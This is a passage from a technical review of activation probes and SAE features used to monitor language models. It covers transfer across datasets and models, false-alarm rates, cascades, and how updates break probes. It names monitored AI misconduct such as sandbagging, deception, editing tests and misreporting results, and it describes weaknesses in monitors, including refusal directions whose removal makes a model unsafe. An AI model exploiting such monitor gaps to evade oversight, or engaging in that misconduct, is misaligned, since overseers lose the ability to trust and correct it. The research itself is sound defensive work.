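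The trouble is that the ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 numbers, but in these data nearly all the variation lay along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can disagree in thousands of dimensions where the activations hardly change, and this disagreement has almost no effect on their scores. The *Mahalanobis cosine similarity* corrects for this by weighting the comparison with Σ, the covariance matrix of the target data:

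cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

The probes w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Suppose the first number in the activation has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The top of the fraction is then 100 − 1 = 99, and both terms under the root are 100 + 1 = 101. The weighted cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, so the probes rank activations almost identically even though they are at right angles. For example, an activation of (10, 1) scores 11 on w_A and 9 on w_B, while (−10, 1) scores −9 and −11.

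The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. It multiplies by the variance, rather than dividing by it as the Mahalanobis distance does, because a direction along which activations vary little has little effect on a score.

With this measure, R² rose from 0.56 to 0.98. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, then explained why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores on bad and good target cases, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve and the groups are equally large, then

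AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. When the target's own probe separates the groups very well, the old probe's weighted cosine with it is close to

s/√(4 + s²)

At s = 1, the weighted cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76. At s = 2, they are 0.71 and 0.92. Both curves flatten similarly as s grows, so AUROC is roughly 0.5 plus 0.56 times the weighted cosine, until AUROC approaches 1.

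The relationship held in eight settings covering three models, several layers, and subjects that included gender classification and ordinary language benchmarks. R² was at least 0.93 in each, while the ordinary cosine's R² fell as low as 0.06. But when Ying and colleagues ignored the covariances between the numbers, a common shortcut with large activations, R² on the language benchmarks fell from 0.94 to 0.002. It was 0.79 on the truthfulness data when the target's probe was a plain difference between averages. In simulations, a single straight line also fit less well when datasets with different shares of bad cases were mixed.

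The method's main drawback is that it needs data from the target setting and a probe already trained on it. Anyone with labelled target data can measure the old feature's AUROC directly, and may not need the old feature at all because they already have a probe built for the target. The weighted cosine is therefore more useful for explaining transfer than for forecasting it. Ying and colleagues suggest replacing the target's probe with a direction found without labels, which would make real forecasts possible, but they have not tested this.

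Someone monitoring twenty existing features can also use the formula without any labels. They can calculate the features' weighted cosines on ordinary traffic to find which ones would mostly raise the same alarms.

### Keeping the parts that transfer

If a probe mixes general and specific directions, removing the specific ones should improve transfer. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, tested this with a probe trained on role-play. The researchers computed the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, then added them one at a time, choosing whichever most improved results on labelled examples of the target. They used only role-play data to train the probe at each step.

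Between 8 and 15 components were enough to raise the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on one insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the target data reached 0.936 and 0.869, respectively. The role-play data therefore contained nearly everything needed to detect the other kinds of deception, but ordinary training had given weight to the wrong components. Keeping the components that the original probe relied on most gave no improvement.

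This search needs labelled target data. To avoid that requirement, the researchers had a language model read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples for each component, describe how the two groups differed, and rate how likely that difference was to carry over to other settings. Nineteen components got the top rating in both runs. A probe on these components reached 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging.

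The gain on sandbagging is too small to make a useful monitor. The study also used only one model, one source dataset and a layer chosen in earlier work because it transferred well. Still, the method is easy to try, and it makes sense to check whether each component describes deception or just the style of the source data.

### Checking reading and steering separately

A feature can work for steering but be useless for monitoring. Bal (2026) demonstrated this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using small artificial models whose true features were known. Researchers often match an SAE feature to a known direction by their ordinary cosine, ignoring its sign. In Bal's better SAE, all 22 features that the model represented well had a match with a cosine of at least 0.90. Two of these matches had cosines above 0.999 but never activated when the feature was present.

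Suppose a model represents one concept along (1, 0) and another along (−1, 0), and the SAE learns a single feature in the direction (1, 0). An SAE feature's score can't go below zero, so an activation of (2, 0) scores 2 but (−2, 0) scores 0, and a monitor using this feature would never detect the second concept. Subtracting the feature's direction would still steer the model towards that concept. In one such case, steering moved the intended output 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average, while switching the feature off had no effect because it was already off.

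Bal also examined an SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven of 83 concepts had a reasonably close match among its features, and one of the matching features never became active on text about its concept. The sample is too small to show how common this problem is in large models. A single feature was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which is another reason not to trust the nearest match.

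Before using an SAE feature as a monitor, a researcher can easily check it by running some examples of the concept through the model and seeing whether the feature activates. Bal recommends testing separately for monitoring and steering, and repeating both tests whenever the SAE is retrained.

The same split appears with ordinary directions. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the directions that steered models best were closer to the plain difference between average activations than the directions that classified best were. Ying and colleagues found that most truth directions specific to one dataset made Llama-8B slightly favour correct answers, whereas a general direction had a small effect the other way. They tested on factual questions, which probably gave directions from factual datasets an advantage. A direction that fails to steer a model may still be a good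 monitor.

### Moving a monitor to another model

Developers replace their models often, and a direction found in one model can't be used directly in another. The same position in the list of activations represents something else in the new model, and the lists may differ in length. To reuse the direction, researchers can run the same unlabelled text through both models and work out how their activations correspond.

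Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, used 600 ordinary sentences to find the rotation that best aligned the activations of two models, then used it to transfer probes from one model to the other. They tested 30 pairings of six models. For three properties of the prompt, such as whether a request was unsafe, the transferred probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of similar probes trained on the new model. More flexible mappings fitted the 600 sentences better but transferred the probes less accurately, because they stretched some directions and shrank others. A close fit on ordinary text is therefore a poor predictor of whether a monitor will work on another model.

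Results were worse when the probe had to predict what the model would do. In one test, it predicted from the prompt whether the model would change its answer to match the user's opinion. AUROC was 0.82 for probes trained on the new model and 0.62 for probes transferred from another model. Simpler probes, based on the difference between average activations, fell only from 0.78 to 0.71. Part of the loss came from the models changing their answers on different prompts, so even a perfectly transferred probe would predict the old model's behaviour.

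Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, described each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred shared example texts, instead of mapping one model onto another. The angle to a given example has the same meaning in every model, so a probe trained on these angles in one model can be used in another without changes. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC, but results varied widely between tasks. For predicting the correct answers to general knowledge questions, AUROC barely changed, from 0.962 to 0.959. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it fell from 0.891 to 0.725, keeping only 58% of the advantage over chance.

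Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, propose a way for developers to check for such a drop before relying on the monitor, without needing labels from the new model. They moved a bank of 11 probes together from a Qwen model to others, matching only the directions the bank uses. On Mistral 7B, AUROC ranged from 0.67 for jailbreaks to 0.97 for sentiment. To check a further concept, they calculate how much of its direction lies within the space the bank covers. If very little does, they warn that nothing in the bank supports the transfer.

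The low-coverage warning is quite often wrong about the result. In a test with a smaller bank, only 1.4% of the privacy-violation probe's direction lay within the covered space, yet the probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on Mistral when it was moved with a mapping of the full activations. Lee and Kondor count cases like this as "silent failures" because no coverage check supported them, even though the monitor worked. Low coverage is a good reason to test a moved monitor on labelled examples rather than discard it.

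These studies changed the model, and sometimes the dataset, but kept the monitored property the same or closely related. Moving a "desperate" direction to a new model and then using it to flag cheating changes both the model and the property, and these results provide no estimate of how much performance is lost when both change.

### When to train a new probe

A new probe is usually the better choice once someone has a few dozen trustworthy examples. Alpman and Altun note that if the original labelled texts are still available, running them through the new model and retraining takes little compute and is usually preferable. They also found that a new probe could match one moved from another model with at most 4 labelled examples for unsafe requests, 21 for truthfulness and 57 for predicting success on maths problems. These comparisons kept the concept the same. A new probe would probably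 need fewer examples to match a feature reused for a different risk.

If real examples are scarce, a language model can write synthetic ones. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured how many a probe needs for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instructions. On Gemma 3 27B, probes for the first two came within a few hundredths of their best AUROC with about 80 synthetic conversations. Probes for instruction following needed several hundred, and scores for two of the four sets were still improving at 590.

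The difference came from variety. For any single kind of conversation, all three concepts needed roughly 10 examples to get half the possible improvement. But examples of one kind of high-stakes situation also taught the probe to recognise the others, while an unjustified refusal taught it little about a reply that ignores a supplied document. Checkervarty gives a rule for estimating this in advance. If a concept covers K kinds of conversation, and T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others, the number of examples needed for one kind should be multiplied by about

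R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

High-stakes situations have four kinds and T = 0.98, so R is 1.12 and one kind nearly covers the rest. Instruction following has six kinds and T = 0.80, so R is 3. The measured value for instruction following was about 5, so the rule gives a rough estimate at best.

The figure of 80 examples also excludes the several hundred or more real labelled conversations per concept that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training. Probes trained on real examples of a given kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 or more, while those trained on synthetic examples levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, and adding more synthetic examples didn't close the gap.

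Misconduct is probably more like instruction following than like high-stakes situations. A model can cheat by editing tests, finding an answer key or misreporting a result, and training a probe on one of these may do little to help it detect the others. Deception shows a similar pattern, since Natarajan and colleagues got their best results by matching probes to types of deception, though they did the matching with hindsight. A new probe is therefore a good way to detect the kinds of misconduct its builder listed, but it can fail on other kinds, just as a reused feature can.

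A developer can start from the old direction and adjust it with new examples, but can't assume that the old direction will help. McKenzie and colleagues found that this approach helped a great deal when their probe stayed on the same concept. But when Alpman and Altun started from a direction moved from another model, it met the standard they had set in advance on only one of four tasks.

Without credible examples of the target risk, a developer cannot measure transfer, but can still write 40 synthetic cases of suspected misconduct and 40 harmless ones that resemble them, then score both sets with the old feature. With samples of that size, the AUROC of a useless feature varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.065, so 0.6 is weak evidence and 0.8 is strong evidence that the feature separates these cases. The same 80 conversations are enough to train a first version of the new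 probe, and the developer can then test the old feature and the new probe on fresh cases to decide which to keep.

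## False alarms in deployment

Researchers often test monitors on data in which half the conversations are bad. In deployment, perhaps one in ten thousand is bad, so a monitor that did very well in the test may produce almost nothing but false alarms.

### When misconduct is rare

Suppose a developer monitors a million conversations, of which 100 are bad. The monitor has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 95 of the bad conversations, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 840 hours to find the 95 real ones.

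For half of the alarms to be real, there can be only 95 false ones. The false positive rate would have to fall to 95/999,900, or about 0.0095%, while the monitor still caught 95% of the bad conversations.

This problem is hard to see from the monitor's AUROC. If the scores of good and bad conversations follow bell curves with the same spread, a monitor with these error rates has an AUROC of about 0.9975. Raising its threshold until the false positive rate is 0.0095% would cut its true positive rate from 95% to about 59%. The table shows what other AUROCs imply under the same assumption.

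| AUROC | Bad cases caught at 1% FPR | Bad cases caught at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 33% |

The first row shows the AUROC of the "going badly" direction in Qwen, one of the better results for a reused feature. In the example above, a monitor like this would raise 10 true alarms and 9,999 false ones.

Real scores may not follow bell curves, so a monitor can perform worse than the table shows. Suppose 8% of harmless conversations score higher than every bad one, perhaps because they are stories about the same kind of misconduct, and the other 92% score lower than every bad one. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold with a false positive rate below 8% catches none of the bad conversations.

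A monitor can become a better alarm while its AUROC falls. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) retrained a monitor that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, to focus on the highest-scoring requests that the model would not refuse. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, and its false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The method isn't dependable, because a version aimed at 5% false alarms caught fewer refusals than before.

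The share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate as much as on the monitor. If 10,000 of the million conversations were bad instead of 100, the original monitor would raise 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so about half would be real. The same feature may therefore be useful for tracking reward hacking in a training run where the model cheats often, but not for finding a rare plot in ordinary traffic.

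### Watching many features

Reading one more feature takes almost no extra compute, so a developer can easily monitor dozens, but the share of transcripts flagged grows with each one. Suppose a developer monitors 50 independent features and flags any transcript in the top 1% for at least one of them. The chance that a transcript is in the top 1% for none of the 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the developer flags about 39% of all transcripts.

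A percentile threshold flags a fixed share of normal traffic even if nothing is wrong. If only one of 50 features tracks the misconduct, the other 49 add little. They flag about 39% of the bad transcripts that the useful feature missed, but picking 39% of all transcripts at random would catch the same share.

If 50 features each flag 1% of transcripts, together they flag 1% if they always flag the same transcripts and 50% if they never overlap. Real features do overlap, and Anthropic's emotion vectors overlap a lot, so watching 50 of them would probably flag fewer than the 39% expected from independent features. Even so, a pipeline that flags the top 1% for each feature, as Anthropic's did for Claude Mythos Preview, needs heavy filtering afterwards.

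To keep the total false alarm rate for 50 independent features at 1%, the developer would have to flag only the top 0.02% of transcripts per feature. A calibration set of 2,000 transcripts is too small to determine that threshold, because fewer than one transcript should exceed it. Requiring three features to be active at once would also lower the total, to about 1.4%, but the monitor would miss more misconduct.

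### Features that respond to the topic

A feature that responds to a topic will flag people who have good reasons to discuss it. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) measured how often this happens with activation directions for harmful requests in five open models. Each direction was the difference between a model's average activations on 100 harmful requests and on 100 ordinary instructions. Schwarz set the threshold for flagging to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests.

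On a broad test, the directions had AUROCs between 0.996 and 0.999. The harmless half of this test was XSTest, 250 requests written to look dangerous, and the directions flagged at most 1.2% of them.

Schwarz then tested the same directions and thresholds on 70 closely matched pairs of requests. In each pair, one request was for help with something harmful and the other was for help with legitimate work on the same topic. For example, one person might want to deploy a malicious program while another wants to analyse it after an attack. AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The directions still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless ones, depending on the model.

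Within a pair, the harmful request usually did score higher, in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs. This doesn't help an alarm that has a single threshold for all topics. Suppose a request about malware starts with a score of 5, a request about picking locks starts with 2, and harmful intent adds 1 to either. The scores are then:

| Topic | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 5 | 6 |
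| Picking locks | 2 | 3 |

The monitor scores the harmful request above the harmless one in every pair, but a threshold low enough to catch the harmful request about locks also flags the harmless request about malware.

Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates was still between 23% and 33%. Three other kinds of classifier, trained on the original data, flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

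Classifiers that used only the frequencies of words or letter sequences also did well on the broad test, with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987, but fell to 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs. A near-perfect score on a broad contrast is therefore weak evidence that a direction tracks harm rather than vocabulary.

The models' activations did contain more useful information. In three of the models, classifiers trained on some matched pairs and tested on others had AUROCs between 0.980 and 0.995. Some of this performance came from wording, since classifiers given only the text reached 0.908 to 0.955 when trained the same way.

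Better source data helped too. Schwarz fitted directions to about 3,000 requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories, using the covariance of the activations to give less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. With thresholds set on similar requests, the fitted directions caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On three further sets of pairs, they caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful requests. The data, the prompt format and the method changed together, so it isn't clear which helped most.

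These false positive rates don't predict the rates in ordinary traffic, because language models wrote the pairs to be difficult and Schwarz alone reviewed them. A monitor whose overall false positive rate looks tolerable could still do a lot of harm to a particular group of users. Suppose 2% of harmless traffic is legitimate security work, and a monitor flags 80% of it but only 0.4% of everything else. The overall false positive rate is about 2%, but four fifths of the false alarms come from security work.

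Schwarz's directions were built for the risk they monitored, since their source task and target risk were both harmful requests. A feature reused for a different risk has the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because nobody chose its source data with that risk in mind.

Developers testing a reused feature should write harmless cases that closely match the bad ones. For a monitor of test tampering, the bad case might be a session where the model edits a test to hide a failure, and the harmless case a session where the user asked the model to update the same test. If the feature scores both about equally, it is tracking edits to tests rather than tampering.

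### What counts as one alarm

A false positive rate also depends on what is being counted. False alarms add up over the steps of an agent's task, just as they do over the tokens of a long transcript. If a monitor flags 5% of harmless steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 23% for 5 steps, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. If the errors tend to occur together, the figure for 10 steps could be as low as 5%. The rate per step therefore doesn't determine how often the monitor will interrupt a harmless task.

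Gao tested this with purpose-built probes on an agent running on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In each task, a tool returned text containing malicious instructions, and the probes had to predict whether the agent would follow them. The agent attempted each task ten times. Gao counted one false alarm for a task if any safe attempt at it set off the monitor, a measure that might matter to a developer whose system retries tasks.

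One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of tasks by mistake, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent had followed the instructions at least once. The threshold had to be above the highest safe score on nearly every calibration task, and with up to ten attempts per task, some of those scores were very high. None of the unsafe attempts in the test reached the threshold.

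A probe's threshold may not carry over to new tasks. Gao set another probe's threshold to flag at most 10% of tasks by mistake, but the probe flagged 18.7% of the test tasks that included a safe attempt. If the calibration and test tasks had been alike, the chance of a result this bad would have been about 0.2%. The exact rates are uncertain because the test covered only one kind of attack and had 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt, fewer than the planned minimum of 40.

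Retries also make a calibration set look larger than it is. Ten attempts at one task are not ten independent examples, because anything unusual about the task affects all of them. Gao calculates that a developer who wants to be 95% confident of a false positive rate below 5% needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, because a monitor that flagged 5% of such cases would have a just under 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of flagging none of the 59. On a benchmark where agents use a web application, Gao had only 23 independent cases, so set no threshold.

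The same calculation gives about 31,500 harmless cases for the 0.0095% rate in the first illustration. A developer with a few hundred transcripts can't show that a monitor is that reliable, however good the monitor is.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at the company Reflection AI to recognise users who want help with cyberattacks, and model output that provides it. They divided each agent session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and had a language model label them. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in the test but 10.8% of harmless chunks.

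The false alarm rate is higher per chunk than per session, even though one flagged chunk is enough to flag a session, because most of the falsely flagged chunks were in sessions that contained harmful chunks elsewhere. The probe flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in harmful sessions, but only 0.8% of the chunks in sessions that were harmless throughout. When the researchers read some of the flagged chunks from harmful sessions, many seemed harmful, so some of the errors were probably in the labels.

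False alarms also clustered within sessions. A session had about 19 chunks on average. If harmless sessions were about that long and errors were independent, a false positive rate of 0.8% per chunk would have flagged about 14% of them, but only 5.4% were flagged. It is therefore better to measure the false positive rate per session directly than to calculate it from the rate per chunk. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold on whole sessions because one false alarm can interrupt a session.

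### What purpose-built monitors achieve

Developers have put a lot of work into purpose-built misuse monitors, using large amounts of labelled data and often more than one direction. The error rates of these monitors are therefore a useful benchmark for reused features.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes from Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the monitors Google deployed with Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for stopping jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system combines a probe with a separate language model.

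| Monitor | Harmless cases flagged | Bad cases caught | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues, high-stakes conversations | 1% | 43% | About a millionth of a language-model monitor |
| Kramár and colleagues, cyberattack requests | 0.7% of short coding prompts, 6.7% of short security questions | 91% of short attacks, 74% of attacks spread over several turns | Less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model classifier |
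| Cunningham and colleagues, weapons jailbreaks | 0.05% of all queries refused | One serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts | 3.5% of the previous system's computation |
| Alfano and colleagues, cyber misuse | 5.4% of harmless test sessions, 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions | 94% of harmful sessions | Output 0.6% slower with an extra graphics processor, 4.8% slower without |

The rows aren't directly comparable because each team used different harmless cases and counting methods. The Anthropic figures describe the whole system, and attacks by people looking for weaknesses don't give an ordinary true positive rate. For the probe alone, at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of a public collection of chats, about 1.4% of recorded attacks succeeded.

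Even for a single monitor, the false positive rate depended heavily on which harmless cases were tested. The Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 11.5% of harmless conversations that discussed security over several turns. The Reflection AI probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions but about 19% of the harmless sessions from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them, though the Gray Swan figure is imprecise because the sample was small. A 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat, like the one reported for deception probes, therefore does little to predict the rate on harmless conversations that resemble the target risk.

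Kramár and colleagues deliberately accepted a higher rate of false alarms on harmless security questions than on ordinary traffic. When choosing thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 25 times as bad as one on a harmless security question, and 10 times as bad as a missed attack. They reasoned that real attacks are very rare and that occasionally flagging a security question is acceptable. A provider whose customers are mostly security professionals would presumably choose different weights.

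They also measured how errors on very long prompts depend on the way a probe combines token scores. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks placed in long prompts. One probe that used the highest token scores caught all of them but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probe in the table averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary prompts. A reused direction with only a plain mean or maximum could easily miss most of its targets or raise many false alarms on long prompts.

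The Reflection AI probe caught 93% of harmful chunks, while the best of three language models that read the text, Kimi K3, caught 73% at a threshold set in the same way. The probe was trained on more than a million labelled chunks and keeps a running memory of the conversation. The language models raised fewer false alarms on ordinary coding sessions, at most 0.09%, but they scored each session as a whole instead of token by token. At a stricter threshold that flagged about 1% of harmless test sessions, the probe caught only 65% of harmful chunks.

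When Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on their model, the probe cut the success rate from 8.3% to 0.56%. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours, though, at least one attack still went unflagged. The attackers had never faced the probe, so they could not have adapted to it.

A reused direction was derived without this training data, so it will probably do worse than these monitors. If a probe trained on a million labelled examples catches most misuse only at a false positive rate of several percent, a direction derived from short stories is unlikely to do so at 0.01%.

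### Cascades

In a *cascade*, a monitor that needs little computation checks everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some extra computation instead of taking up a person's time or causing a refused request, so the first stage can raise far more of them.

Suppose a probe scores the million conversations from the first illustration and passes on 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the harmless ones. A language model then reads 90 bad conversations and 49,995 harmless ones. If it flags 90% of those bad conversations and 0.1% of those harmless ones, the cascade produces 81 true alarms and 50 false ones, and the language model reads only about 5% of the traffic.

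That result is optimistic, because the harmless conversations that reach the language model are the ones that looked suspicious to the probe. If the language model wrongly flags 2% of these instead of 0.1%, there are 1,000 false alarms and only about 7% of alarms are real. A developer therefore has to measure the language model's errors on conversations that the probe has passed on. The ten bad conversations that the probe missed also never reach the language model, so the cascade can't catch more than 90% of the misconduct.

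Anthropic's system works this way. In a one-month trial on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a language model, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, the language model would read about 55,000 of every million queries, and the system would flag 500 for refusal. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier paper by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model with almost no extra computation, and that they worked well as a first stage.

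Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. They use the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and send the cases in between to a language model. Passing about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the difference was within the margin of error. This kind of cascade could also match or beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

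McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median to a second monitor, then averaged the two monitors' scores for those conversations. This worked better than either monitor alone for the same amount of compute. Choosing conversations near the median suited their test data, because half the conversations were high-stakes and the uncertain cases lay near the middle. When misconduct is rare, the median conversation is harmless, so it makes more sense to send the conversations with the highest scores.

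OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a first stage could have a false positive rate of 20% to 40%. That is much higher than the rate any alarm that goes straight to a person could have, and this tolerance is the main reason to hope that reused features can be useful. Even the 50 independent features that flagged 39% of transcripts would fall within the range, although they would save only about 60% of the language model's work.

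But the first stage must also catch most of the bad cases. The next table shows how well a feature would do as a first stage, again assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| AUROC | Bad cases passed on at 5% FPR | Bad cases passed on at 20% FPR | FPR needed to pass on 95% of bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 27% | 58% | 73% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 83% | 43% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 93% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 99% | 5% |

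Whether the top row is acceptable depends on what the developer would do without the feature. If a language model already reads every transcript, using the feature to filter what it reads would either miss many bad cases or save little work. If the developer can have only 5% of transcripts read and now picks them at random, choosing them by the feature would find more than five times as many bad cases. A weak reused feature is therefore more useful for prioritizing transcripts than for excluding them from review.

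Responding to the topic is much less of a problem when a monitor only selects requests for a second check. Schwarz's directions caught nearly all the harmful requests and flagged few of the XSTest requests that only look dangerous, so they could select requests for a language model that then judges what the user is asking for. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's safeguards already use a lightweight topic filter as the first stage of checking for misuse.

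This division of work suits misuse better than hidden misconduct by the monitored model, where the language model may dismiss a correct flag because the text looks innocent. Anthropic's system reduces this risk by keeping the probe's score in the final score, with a weight of 0.55 to the language model's 0.45. The two made fairly different errors on jailbreaks, and combining them stopped more attacks than either alone. To choose such weights for a reused feature, a developer would need some labelled examples of the target risk. A feature that often responds to the wrong thing should get a much smaller weight.

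## What later training does to the monitor

So far, researchers have mostly tested the monitor on a model that stays the same. In practice, developers keep training their models, and even training unrelated to the monitor changes the activations it reads. Some training also puts pressure on the monitor, either indirectly, for example by rewarding answers that a lie detector classifies as honest, or directly, by penalising the model whenever a feature becomes active.

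### Training that ignores the monitor

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how routine updates affect linear probes on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that were unsafe rather than only dangerous-looking. Duan trained them on the original models, updated the models in twelve ways, and tested the unchanged probes again. The updates were either *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, or fine-tuning with LoRA add-ons.

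Quantization lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases, but fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUROC below 0.70. Bakker and Louizos also found that fine-tuning damaged probes much more than quantization did. In one of their tests, fine-tuning on only 256 examples of refusals lowered the performance of ordinary probes by 8.1 points.

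How much a probe degraded also depended on the concept it detected. Across all of Duan's updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information, but in only 8% for unsafe requests. Some of the fine-tuning trained the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations that the personal information probe read. However, fine-tuning on refusals hardly affected the probe for unsafe requests, so training a behaviour doesn't always break the related monitor.

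New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, which suggests that fine-tuning had usually moved the concept to a different direction rather than erased it. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running the same texts through both versions of a model and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, though Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70.

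Later training can also make a monitor's threshold unreliable without changing its AUROC. Suppose harmless conversations score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the monitor now flags 9% of harmless conversations.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that updating a model often changes a probe's false positive rate. They trained probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model with its publicly released successor. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. The table shows two of the updates, both to Mistral 7B.

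| Update | AUROC | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to chat model | 0.917 to 0.911 | 40% to 79% | 1% to 15% |
| Chat model to its next version | 0.978 to 0.973 | 74% to 37% | 1% to less than 0.1% |

The update from one chat model to the next is more worrying, because a developer who sees fewer alarms may think the model has improved.

After each update, a developer can score a saved set of harmless prompts again and use the results to choose a new threshold. In the nine comparisons Shire and Kim report, this brought the average false positive rate back to within 4% of its target. They also used the average and spread of the harmless scores to check whether an old threshold still worked. In one set of tests, this check caught 92% of the damaged cases, while a rule based on AUROC caught 2%. Choosing a new threshold this way and checking the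 old one both suit reused features, because neither needs examples of misconduct. Duan's kind of repair also needs a new threshold. When Shire and Kim fitted the map in one common way, the false positive rate was at least 1.5 times too high or too low in every case they tested.

### Feature drift

SAE features can change in a way that is harder to notice. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to their chat versions. The SAEs reconstructed the chat models' activations only 7% to 8% worse, and much of this loss came from the change in text rather than in the model.

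However, the two versions of a model often used different features for the same text. Galichin and colleagues looked at the tokens on which the activations had changed most, typically 13% to 17% of all tokens. Of the features active in either version on these tokens, only 10% to 50% were active in both. The researchers call this *feature drift*. The old dictionary still fits the new model, but chat training has changed when features become active.

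The researchers studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B in more detail. They ranked features by how much more active each was on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only 5 of the top 64 features appeared in both rankings. The chat model's features were also more closely tied to refusing. When the researchers combined them into a direction and removed it from the activations, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. When they did the same with the base model's features, about 70% of the answers were still safe.

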